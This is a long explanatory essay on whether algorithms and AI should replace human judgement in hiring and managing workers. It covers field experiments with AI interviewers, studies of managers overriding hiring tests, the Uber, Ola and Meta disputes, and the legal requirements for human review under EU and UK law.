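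Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants in the human group and 9.73% in the AI group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Only 15% of the recruiters in a survey had predicted more offers, and 61% had thought the AI's interviews would be worse.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to remain after a month. This suggests that the additional offers did not result from lower hiring standards, which should have made the additional people more likely to drop out. However, a month is a short period, even in an industry where many people leave quickly. A 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

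Transcripts suggest that the AI did well partly because it covered more topics on average. Its interviews counted as comprehensive 42% of the time, compared with 39% for human interviews. The 2026 revision also describes the AI's interviews as more consistent while still responsive to what each applicant said. If one recruiter asks Ruth what she did before and another runs out of time to ask, her prospects depend on which of them calls her. An interviewer that always asks reduces that kind of noise.

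Recruiters who conducted an interview also assessed it, while those who assessed an AI's interview had never spoken to the applicant. The recruiters assessing AI interviews gave higher interview scores but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. The benefit may therefore come partly from having someone who wasn't in the conversation make the decision. Recruiters in the human group had spoken to the applicants but didn't choose people who stayed longer, which counts against the idea that meeting an applicant gives a recruiter an insight that a recording can't.

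The experiment also doesn't show that the company could do without recruiters, because they made every hiring decision. The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones, which uses up some of the time saved. The jobs were entry-level and demand for staff was more or less continuous, so recruiters could make an offer to everyone who was good enough. At a firm with one vacancy, a better interview can change who gets the job but not the number of offers. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study. The company supplied the data and had no role in the analysis.

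### Which interviewer applicants prefer

When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a person, 78% chose the AI. They may have been nervous about talking to a stranger or wanted to finish the interview sooner. The way the company offered the choice may also have influenced them. If applicants didn't respond in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some chose while already talking to it. On average, those who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a person.

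Applicants interviewed by AI and those interviewed by humans were almost equally likely to recommend the company to a friend. Applicants found the AI less natural, but only 3.3% reported discrimination because of their sex after AI interviews, compared with 6% after human interviews. These answers come from a survey that just 14% of the invited applicants completed.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) gave people a series of choices between invented hiring processes, some involving a human and others run by AI alone. Of the 1,911 respondents who saw both kinds, 77% chose the processes with a human more often. This is compatible with the 78% in the Philippines, where everyone knew that a person would decide and applicants chose only who would ask the questions. An applicant can sensibly want an AI to interview her and a person to judge her answers.

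The 77% also doesn't mean that the other 23% would rather have AI alone, because each respondent made only eight choices. In a simulation where everybody had the same preference, chance alone made respondents differ almost as much as they did in the experiment. A mild preference for human involvement that most people share would fit the results about as well as two groups with opposing preferences.

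### Managers who overrule a test

Suppose Ruth's interview goes well, but her test result puts her in the lowest category. The recruiter wants to hire her anyway because of the stall. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) investigated what happens when people make exceptions like this.

"Discretion in Hiring" covers 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. The firms had introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. HR managers saw the rating and were encouraged to consider it, but could still hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long people stayed, which matters to these employers because half of the workers left within about 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training.

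To check whether the test was useful, the researchers first compared workers hired with and without it. The firms had introduced it at different locations at different times, which let the researchers allow for other changes. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

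Hoffman and colleagues compared managers by how often they made exceptions. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even compared with managers whose applicants had similar test scores. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

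The study didn't randomly assign some managers to follow the test. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned down an offer would appear to have made an exception. Managers might also make more exceptions in months when the green applicants were unusually weak in ways the colours don't reflect. Hoffman and colleagues checked for such problems as far as the data allowed, and the pattern remained.

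Managers could have been accepting shorter service in exchange for something else, such as speed. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that exceptions led to more productive staff.

The managers may still have known something useful. Those who hired a yellow applicant had presumably seen something they liked, and without that knowledge the gap between yellow and green workers might have been wider than 12 days. But the study implies that bias and mistakes also led to exceptions, and that on average they did more harm than the managers' private information did good. The manager who knows about Ruth's stall has a relevant fact, but head office can't distinguish her exception from one made by a colleague who hired a man because they support the same football team.

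If a firm made every manager follow the colours, it would lose the good exceptions along with the bad. It could instead ask managers to write down their reason before making an exception, and later compare how long the workers hired that way stayed. If people who had been self-employed stayed longer than their scores suggested, the firm could add previous self-employment to the test. The work in this study suits a formula unusually well because everyone does essentially one task, alone, and the results are easy to count. A manager's impressions may be more useful when she hires someone for a team of four, although the evidence on unstructured interviews is a reason to check whether they are.

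### Choosing the people one works with

Bhargava and Assadi accept most of this evidence against interviewers, but argue that prediction is not the only purpose of an interview. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work on why people value having a choice, which isn't always because they will choose well. A present can mean more because a friend picked it, even if a shop assistant would have picked something better. Bhargava and Assadi think the same applies at work, because people spend much of their lives with their colleagues and have reason to want a say in choosing them. If an algorithm made every hiring decision, that value would be lost however accurate the algorithm became.

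Unlike a concern for accuracy, this argument explains why a team of four might reasonably want to meet its fifth member before she starts, even if a test has already identified the best applicant. The conclusion is also modest, since Bhargava and Assadi say only that algorithms shouldn't replace interviews entirely.

The main difficulty is that the team benefits from making the choice, while the applicant is harmed if it is a bad one. People may pick their friends for any reason, because nobody is entitled to their friendship, but Ruth needs the income and has a claim to fair consideration. The sociologist Lauren Rivera found that elite professional firms often favoured applicants who shared their interviewers' leisure pursuits and style of self-presentation. If choosing colleagues is valuable because it expresses the choosers' preferences, it has that value both when they pick someone who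 skis as they do and when they avoid someone with a foreign accent. Anyone who defends the choice on these grounds has to say which preferences count, and the more they rule out, the less the choice is the team's own.

As a compromise, the employer could use a test to select three applicants who could all do the job well, and let the team choose among them. The team would keep a real choice, but its whims could do only limited damage. The team might still reject someone because of an accent, so the employer would have to watch for patterns in whom its teams reject.

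The argument also applies to fewer interviews than it first seems to. In the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, hiring managers were unlikely to supervise the daily work of the people they hired. The recruiters in the Philippines worked for a different company from the one the applicants would join. Neither group was choosing its own colleagues, so they would lose little of the value that Bhargava and Assadi describe if they were replaced.

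However, Bhargava and Assadi mention that candidates, especially experienced ones, often use the interview to assess the employer as well. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants asked fewer questions when the AI interviewed them. The paper counts this among the differences that favour the AI, because in human-led interviews applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. For Ruth, though, those questions may be the best way to find out what the job is like. An AI can tell her the hours and the pay, but it can't show her how her future team leader reacts when she asks about time off.

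### The relation between employer and employee

In a 2019 HR Research Institute survey of 484 human resources professionals, the most commonly mentioned ethical worry about AI in hiring was that it would "dehumanise" the process. Fewer mentioned bias. In *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, Fritts and Cabrera try to work out what this worry amounts to. Here, "dehumanise" means removing the human presence from something that used to have it. In other contexts it means regarding people as less than human, which employers don't do when they buy screening software. Removing the human presence isn't wrong in itself, since people don't generally object to a robot vacuuming the floor.

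Fritts and Cabrera think replacing human judgement with AI in hiring may be wrong because it damages a relationship. They draw on the philosopher James Rachels, who observed that people behave differently with their children, their employees and their mothers-in-law, and tell them different things. These patterns partly define each relationship. Employers and employees have such patterns too, so their relationship is a distinct kind and more than an exchange of work for money. Fritts and Cabrera say the same of employers and applicants.

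Fritts and Cabrera attribute the harm to a change in values. A human recruiter can care about many things in an applicant, including some that are hard to put into words, while an algorithm needs a measurable target. They compare this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that Twitter turns communication into a game. People talk to each other for many reasons, but the site counts likes and followers, and its users may start to care about those instead. Similarly, an employer that selects staff by predicted sales might come to see them as predicted sales, and applicants might learn to present themselves that way.

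This could happen without any error or bias in the algorithm. But people can apply the same simple values. A recruiter with a monthly hiring target, a three-point rating scale and ten minutes per call also reduces applicants to a few measures, and the recruiters in the Philippines worked much like this. If that is enough to damage Ruth's relationship with her employer, the simple measures cause the damage, and having a human recruiter doesn't prevent it. If she can still form a good relationship with her employer after she starts, it's unclear why she couldn't do so after an algorithm had selected her.

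Fritts and Cabrera could answer that a recruiter, unlike an algorithm with a fixed target, can at least look beyond the rating scale. This seems right for a small business where the owner interviews Ruth and will work beside her. The interview is the first of their many conversations, and what the owner promises in it matters later. The answer seems much less plausible for a call centre with thousands of applicants, where Ruth will probably never speak to her recruiter again.

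Retention is only indirect evidence of how applicants feel about the employer. If talking to an AI had soured them on it, they might have turned down more offers or left sooner, and in the Philippines they did neither. But people who need the money may stay in a job where they feel that nobody knows them. Zhao and Wei report that applicants also judge a hiring procedure by whether it relates to the job and lets them show what they can do, and by whether they get an explanation of the decision and respectful treatment. An employer could ask new staff about these things after six months and compare the answers of those interviewed by an AI with the answers of those who had talked to a recruiter. It could also have Ruth's future team leader phone her before she accepts the offer, so that their relationship starts with a conversation between the two of them.

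## Decisions about employees

Suppose the call centre hires Ruth. Software may then choose which calls she takes, rate how she handles them and flag her for dismissal. These are forms of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. Her employer can record far more about her at work than a recruiter could learn from her application. But her manager also sees her every day and may know things that no system records.

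### Three tests for management software

In *AI in human resource management*, Berg and Johnston (2025) propose three tests for AI systems used to manage employees, based on a review of research for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour. First, the employer must be able to define and measure the objective. Second, the data must be accurate and suit that objective. Third, the programming must serve the objective in the situations that come up, and the people who use the system should be able to find out how it works.

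In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada tried out a hiring system meant to find people with a "growth mindset", roughly the belief that one can improve by learning. The software transcribed recorded interviews and gave higher scores to candidates who used more words such as "growth", "development" and "learning". But using these words often doesn't show that a candidate learns anything. Data from a more varied group of candidates wouldn't fix this, because the software would still count the wrong thing. Berg and Johnston think that objectives nobody can properly measure are a bigger problem in hiring than unrepresentative data, which critics mention more often. They add that human interviewers can make the same mistake.

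The paper doesn't estimate how often systems fail these tests. It cites a 2023 survey of large organisations in which fewer than half had got business value from their investments in this kind of technology, but a lack of business value doesn't show that a system made wrong decisions about workers.

### Assigning work

Employers have used algorithms to schedule work since the 1950s, and scheduling software often passes the tests. An airport needs its baggage handlers at whichever plane has just landed, and aircraft data show when one is late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Massachusetts used an algorithm to match nursing staff with understaffed care homes, and the number of staff per resident rose. Berg and Johnston point out that the people who reported this success didn't mention the nurses it affected.

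A scheduling system at Ruth's call centre would have her availability, her training and the number of calls at each hour. It wouldn't include her Friday swaps with a colleague whose son has hospital appointments unless someone entered them. A manager who knows about the swaps can keep them going, but can also give the best shifts to friends, which a program with published rules wouldn't do.

Some call centres also use software that profiles workers and callers from earlier calls, then pairs individual workers with individual callers to increase sales or improve service. The profiles may include personality traits and demographic facts, and Berg and Johnston object that the inferences from these lack scientific support. The pairing is fully personalised, but it may be based on an inaccurate profile of the worker.

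Tailoring a decision to someone can also harm them when the information about them is accurate. On platforms that offer work job by job, software can use the offers each worker accepts or rejects to estimate how little they will work for. Workers who accept less may then get lower offers, which the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. If a worker urgently needed money for rent, such a system would pay her less. A standard hourly rate protects her because it doesn't depend on how badly she needs the money. Berg and Johnston warn that personalised pay could also lower women's wages, since women are more likely to accept low offers than men with equal credentials.

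### Rating performance

How an employer assigns work affects how well its ratings measure performance. Suppose Ruth solves the problem in 80% of ordinary calls and 50% of calls from angry customers, while her colleague Tom solves it in 75% and 45%. Ruth is better at both. But the software that assigns calls sends her angry callers 60% of the time, because she stayed calm with the first few, and sends them to Tom only 20% of the time. Overall, Ruth solves 62% of her callers' problems and Tom solves 69%, so a ranking by overall rate puts him first.

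A manager who listened to some of the calls might notice this. A programmer could also correct it by comparing workers on the same kind of call, if the system records which callers were angry. Either way, someone has to suspect the comparison is unfair before anyone fixes it.

Counting is most reliable where the work is repetitive. In warehouses, workers scan each item they collect, so the employer knows how fast they are. The employer can use the average speed to set targets, and workers who fall below a minimum may get a warning. Berg and Johnston accept that such software meets their three tests, but say that it is usually bad for workers, who face high and rising targets. A system can therefore pass the tests and still be unfair, for example if the employer measures output accurately but sets a pace that injures people.

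In other jobs, the software measures something easier to record than performance. Berg and Johnston give these examples:

| What the software records | What the employer uses it to judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether office staff are active in Microsoft Teams | How well they work | Useful work away from the computer |
| How often two colleagues interact online | How well they are engaged with their work | Whether they are cooperating or quarrelling |
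| Meat processors' movements, from wearable sensors | How much of their time is productive | A fault on the assembly line that leaves them with nothing to do |
| How an applicant inflates a digital balloon in a game | Willingness to take risks and speed of reaction | Whether she would behave the same way at work |

All four measures depend on a digital trace, and much of any job doesn't leave one. Berg and Johnston mention a protest called working to rule, in which staff do only what their job descriptions require. It can be very disruptive, which suggests that employers normally rely heavily on work the descriptions leave out. If Ruth spends a week helping a new colleague through his first difficult calls, her numbers fall and his may rise. Her manager may be the only person who can explain both changes.

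A rating can also fail to help the person it describes. One freelancing platform replaced its scoring system without notice and kept the new calculation secret so that freelancers couldn't manipulate their scores. As a result, freelancers couldn't tell what they were doing well or how to improve. If a supplier won't tell managers in an ordinary firm what its score includes, they can hardly use it to coach an employee like Ruth, because neither they nor she would understand it.

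Berg and Johnston don't compare these ratings with managers' own, which can be biased and inconsistent too. The gaps in performance data are good evidence that an employer shouldn't rely on the software alone, but not that managers' ratings are more accurate.

### Systems that workers helped to design

At BT, a British telecommunications company, managers used to tell repair technicians which jobs to do. The company then built software that gives each qualified technician a list of suitable jobs, and the technician chooses what to do and where. BT designed the software with the technicians, and both technicians and managers understood that technicians would need freedom to deal with problems the program couldn't foresee.

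Berg and Johnston report that productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third. They don't describe a comparison group, so other changes at BT may explain part of the improvement. The arrangement is still instructive, because neither the software nor a manager has to know everything relevant about the technicians. For example, a technician who has to collect his daughter at four can choose a job near her school without explaining why.

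One case involves managers and human resources staff at a multinational company, which spent two years developing a system to identify promising applicants. When the first version's choices differed from those of the hiring managers, the developers asked the managers to write down why they accepted or rejected people, and retrained the system with those reasons. The system still had shortcomings, so the company combined software with human assessment. It also used a simpler statistical method instead of a neural network so that people could follow the results.

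This process can bring managers' prejudices into a system as well as their knowledge. If managers write that applicants with a certain accent "wouldn't fit in", a system trained to match their judgements will learn to reject such people. It would be better to check whether the people it recommends do the job well, but the company found that the system couldn't produce a definition of a good employee.

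### Dismissals at Uber and Ola

Suppose Ruth, who works at a call centre, gives three refunds to the same address in a week, and the company's software flags this as possible fraud. The records may not show why she gave them, but her manager may know that a whole street received faulty routers. If the company dismisses Ruth without asking her or her manager, an honest worker could lose her income.

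Drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola took a similar complaint to court. When either company deactivates a driver's account, the driver can no longer get work through its app, which resembles dismissal even if the driver isn't legally an employee. In a separate dispute, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that studies working conditions.

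In one of the Uber cases, the company had sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, records that three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers personally or heard their side, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The drivers wanted the data and reasoning behind the decisions. Under European data protection law, part of their claim depended on whether Uber had made the decisions solely by automated means.

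Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this description in March 2021, according to the law firm De Clercq. The drivers hadn't contested it, according to the legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). In the case against Ola, the same court found that one decision was fully automated and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. No Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

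In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied with Uber's account. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. WageIndicator reports that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of a conversation. BDK Advokati's account is that the court treated the deactivations as solely automated, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) likewise describes the reviews as symbolic. (WageIndicator's last paragraph states the opposite, but that conflicts with its own account of the court's reasoning.)

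The court decided two related cases on the same day. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. According to WageIndicator, the other concerned Ola's allocation of rides, its "earning profile" of each driver and a score for the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the drivers' requests but refused one driver's, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three judgments. Uber had to disclose which factors its systems used and roughly how much weight each had. Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court said they could disclose some information without revealing everything.

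Uber didn't comply in time. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day, as Eurofound records.

In these judgments, it counted against Uber that it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed. Its position resembles that of the head teacher who signs a list without opening the files. If the team in Kraków had kept notes of what it asked each driver and why it believed or rejected the answer, the court could have assessed the team's contribution. The judgments don't show that the drivers were innocent or that Uber's software was inaccurate, because the drivers had asked for information and the court didn't have to decide who had committed fraud.

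Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting this right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Workers have just as much reason to want an explanation when a person formally makes the decision but relies mostly on an algorithm. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority took the broader view that the right extends beyond fully automated decisions. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company can disclose less about its software if it adds a real reviewer.

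The argument about Uber's reviewers may have continued. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, and that Uber maintains people reviewed every permanent deactivation. But this is a company blog post, which is weak evidence for a fine of that size.

### The lawsuit against Meta

Twenty-six current and former Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2026. They allege that Meta used AI to choose people for mass layoffs, and that this disproportionately affected workers who had disabilities or had taken medical or parental leave (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). The layoffs covered about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce.

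According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Decided Who Got Fired'* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that Meta scored and ranked staff with several internal systems. These allegedly used records of keystrokes and other activity, performance ratings that an algorithm helped to adjust, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools. Someone on leave can't add to such figures. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Discriminated Against Workers on Protected Leave* reports that the plaintiffs include a scientist who learned of her layoff days before giving birth and a manager who was let go 16 days into medical leave.

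Meta denies the claims. Its spokesperson said that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". When the outlets reported the case, no court had ruled on any of the allegations. The plaintiffs were asking for an order to stop the layoffs while private arbitrators considered their individual claims. The layoffs were due to take effect on 22 July.

To support the allegation that the layoffs fell disproportionately on people who had taken leave, the plaintiffs would need to show that leave was more common among those laid off than among comparable staff who kept their jobs. Their own histories can't show this. All 26 had taken protected leave in the previous two years, but people who hadn't would have had no reason to join the lawsuit. If, for example, 6% of Meta's staff had taken leave, even choosing the 8,000 people at random would have included about 480 who had.

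The alleged mechanism is plausible, though. An engineer who completes 40 tasks a month but is away for three months finishes 360 in a year, while an equally productive colleague finishes 480. Software that compares their totals would score her 25% lower. Dividing each total by the months worked would remove the difference, so better programming is a more suitable fix for this error than a manager's review. A manager would be more useful where the leave has affected the work itself, for example because the engineer handed over her best project just before it succeeded.

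Both sides could also be partly right about who decided. Managers might have made the final choice from a list ranked by software, without knowing the work of the people on it. The dispute would then be about what those managers read, whom they asked and how often they departed from the ranking. An announcement that people made the decisions doesn't answer those questions.

### How people react to assessment by an algorithm

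Some workers object to such systems even when they can't point to a particular error. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, investigated what people find unjust about algorithmic decisions. The invented cases they presented all involved a computer deciding against someone, for example by refusing them a promotion, a loan or cheap car insurance.

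In interviews with 19 people in a British city, several called the decisions impersonal. One said sarcastically that the refused promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee". Another objected to "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". When an explanation compared an employee called Jing with a similar one who had done badly, a participant answered that Jing might not do badly too, which is the demand for individual justice.

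Other participants found the same kind of reasoning acceptable, especially when the person could have acted differently. One thought that a driver with many accidents deserved to pay more. Another objected to considering someone's sex or place of birth, because nobody chooses them. Jorgensen's requirement that people be able to control the facts used against them seems to match a common intuition.

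The researchers then ran two online studies. In one, 325 people rated 12 cases each, and those who thought the process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.69). People's understanding of the process was less closely related to whether they thought it was fair (0.40). An earlier review of 45 studies, mostly about decisions by people, found a correlation of 0.48 between the fairness of a process and the fairness of its outcome. People may therefore judge algorithms and managers by much the same standards, although answering the questions one after another could also have made their ratings more alike.

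The type of explanation given for the computer's decision made little difference when each person saw only one type. In the other online study, 65 people compared several explanations of the same decision. They generally reacted worst to an explanation that cited one similar earlier case, and better to one that described what the person would have to change. The type of explanation accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in how fair they rated a loan decision. This study covered only loans and insurance, so the figure may not apply to promotions.

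Binns and colleagues had no group in which a person made the decision, so their results can't show that people would have objected less to a manager's decision. They also dropped questions about dignity and respect after early tests, because participants found them hard to apply to a computer. The cases were hypothetical, and the study predates today's language models, which can hold a conversation with the employee before recommending anything.

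Later experiments studied these reactions more directly. Newman and colleagues (2020) examined the feeling of being reduced to numbers, and Chun and colleagues (2024) studied the feeling that an algorithm's assessment lacks respect and individual consideration.

### Whether a feeling of disrespect shows disrespect

Suppose the call centre's software gives Ruth a low rating and she feels insulted. Her employer has practical reasons to care, since she may stop trying or leave, but her feeling doesn't prove that anyone treated her with disrespect. She might feel just as insulted if a careful manager gave her the same accurate rating. A charming manager might also make her feel valued while passing her over for promotion because of her accent.

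If respect means recognition respect, giving weight to someone's standing as a person, whether Ruth received it depends on how others treated her. Her feeling is evidence of how they treated her, and the strength of that evidence depends on why she feels that way. If she is upset because nobody asked why her calls took so long, she and her employer can check whether anyone did. The Uber drivers had this kind of complaint, because the company cut them off before anyone had heard their side. If Ruth only dislikes the idea of a computer rating her, she may be right to, but showing why would take an argument like Susienka's.

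Some acts, though, are disrespectful partly because of what people take them to mean. An employer who dismisses someone by text message insults her largely because most people regard it as an insult. If nearly everyone also found it insulting to be rated by software, an employer who knew that and did it anyway would show some disregard for its staff. But such meanings change. People might once have found it rude to let a machine answer the telephone, and many of the applicants in the Philippines chose an AI interviewer.

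An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give every participant the same low rating and the same reasons, but tell some that it came from a manager and others that it came from software. They could also truthfully tell half of each group that the assessment considered everything the employee said. If people in that half resented software no more than a manager, the extra resentment was mainly about what they assumed software ignores, which a better system could fix. If they still resented software more, they objected to being judged by software at all. Neither result would settle the philosophical question of whether they are right to object.

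### Likierman's case for managerial judgement

In London Business School's *Good news for humans*, Andrew Likierman, a former dean of the school, argues that AI can't replace managers' judgement, which he defines as combining relevant knowledge and experience with personal qualities to form opinions and make decisions. He says machines have no consciousness, conscience, emotion or empathy, can't form an opinion, and are poor at recognising what is relevant in context or anticipating people's idiosyncrasies.

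London Business School's *Why human judgement is essential in the age of AI* sets out the six elements of judgement from Likierman's book *Judgement at Work*: relevant knowledge, awareness of context, trust, feelings and beliefs, choice, and delivery. A manager deciding whether to warn Ruth would need to know the call centre's standards, find out what happened that week and consider whose account to trust. The manager would also have to notice whether an old argument with Ruth was affecting the decision, choose between a warning and more training, and carry out that choice. Likierman accepts that AI may do some of this better, such as finding relevant knowledge, and that machines are fast and consistent, and don't get bored, ill or greedy.

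His evidence is mainly examples. He cites *Deep Medicine* by the doctor Eric Topol, which describes AI outperforming people in parts of radiology and recommends that doctors and machines work together. That supports a division of labour in medicine, but neither article cites a study that compares managers' decisions about staff with those made by software. The hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues comes closer to that comparison, and its results favour the test over the managers who made exceptions to it.

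Some items on his list also need different kinds of support. An employer can test whether software responds to relevant context, as Amina's school could with a language model. The software's lack of consciousness matters to Ruth's case only if it makes the decision worse or if she is owed a conscious decision-maker. Because Likierman's definition includes personal qualities, it nearly excludes machines, however good their decisions are.

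Likierman's argument is most persuasive for decisions with no precedent, too little data or unusual trade-offs, which he considers most of what senior managers do. If the call centre has to choose between closing Ruth's team and cutting everyone's hours, managers can't use records of past calls to settle how much each person's livelihood should count. But Likierman also says that people develop judgement through experience and continued learning, and that it isn't a mystical gift. Unprecedented decisions give managers few chances to learn from their mistakes.

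## Human review in law and in practice

Several laws require a person to take part in decisions such as dismissing a worker or rejecting a job application. They differ in who must review the decision, when, and what the reviewer can change. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Uber couldn't convince the Amsterdam court that its team in Kraków had carried out this kind of review.

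### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human at the organisation to intervene. That review usually happens after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

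Article 22 doesn't define how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A head teacher who signs a list without reading it would not meet this standard.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency gave her only an outline, arguing that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.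 If the lender alone counted as the decision-maker, the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

After this ruling, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click to approve an automated result. The company that sells a hiring test may itself be making decisions about applicants if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. But the ruling leaves many cases uncertain. A recruiter who departs from the test in one case out of 50 is probably drawing on it strongly, but it is much less clear how a court would treat one who departs from it in one case out of five.

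Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it, which would make the exception easier to use. EU governments were still negotiating in May 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a revised text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The package's AI provisions moved faster, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes.

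### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates systems more than individual decisions. It classes certain uses as high-risk. In education these include deciding who gets into a school, marking pupils' work and assessing what level of education someone should receive. In employment they include filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring performance and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Software that decided whether Amina must repeat the year would probably count as high-risk. A dropout score that only helps allocate mentors is harder to classify, because the Act's list doesn't mention dropout prediction.

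The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The school or employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules don't require an overseer to look at every decision. One well-trained employee could supervise software that rejects thousands of applicants without opening any applications herself, provided she could step in when something went wrong. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

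The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU institutions agreed in May to delay them, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education and employment among the areas covered by the new timetable. The Council adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Schools and employers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

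### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's strictest requirement for a human decision is in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. For other important decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job, the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.

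The directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override the system, and it bars the platform from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. Other laws mostly ignore the problem this addresses, which is that reviewers are safer agreeing with the system. An employee can blame the software if she accepts a wrong fraud alert, but not if she rejects a correct one.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and many may be late. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. Most of the Czech draft law would take effect in January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had taken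 no steps. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on the German debate, notes that the directive leaves much of its implementation to member states, so a driver's protection could vary between countries.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide four safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

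The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, including health information. As a result, the law makes it easier for Amina's school to automate a decision that ignores her mother's illness than one that considers it. If the school added her account of the illness to the data, the software would have more information about her, but the school would then need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis before it could let the software decide alone.

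The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can settle that by regulation for particular kinds of case. The standard for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions are not entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, which the head teacher who signed the list without reading it also had.

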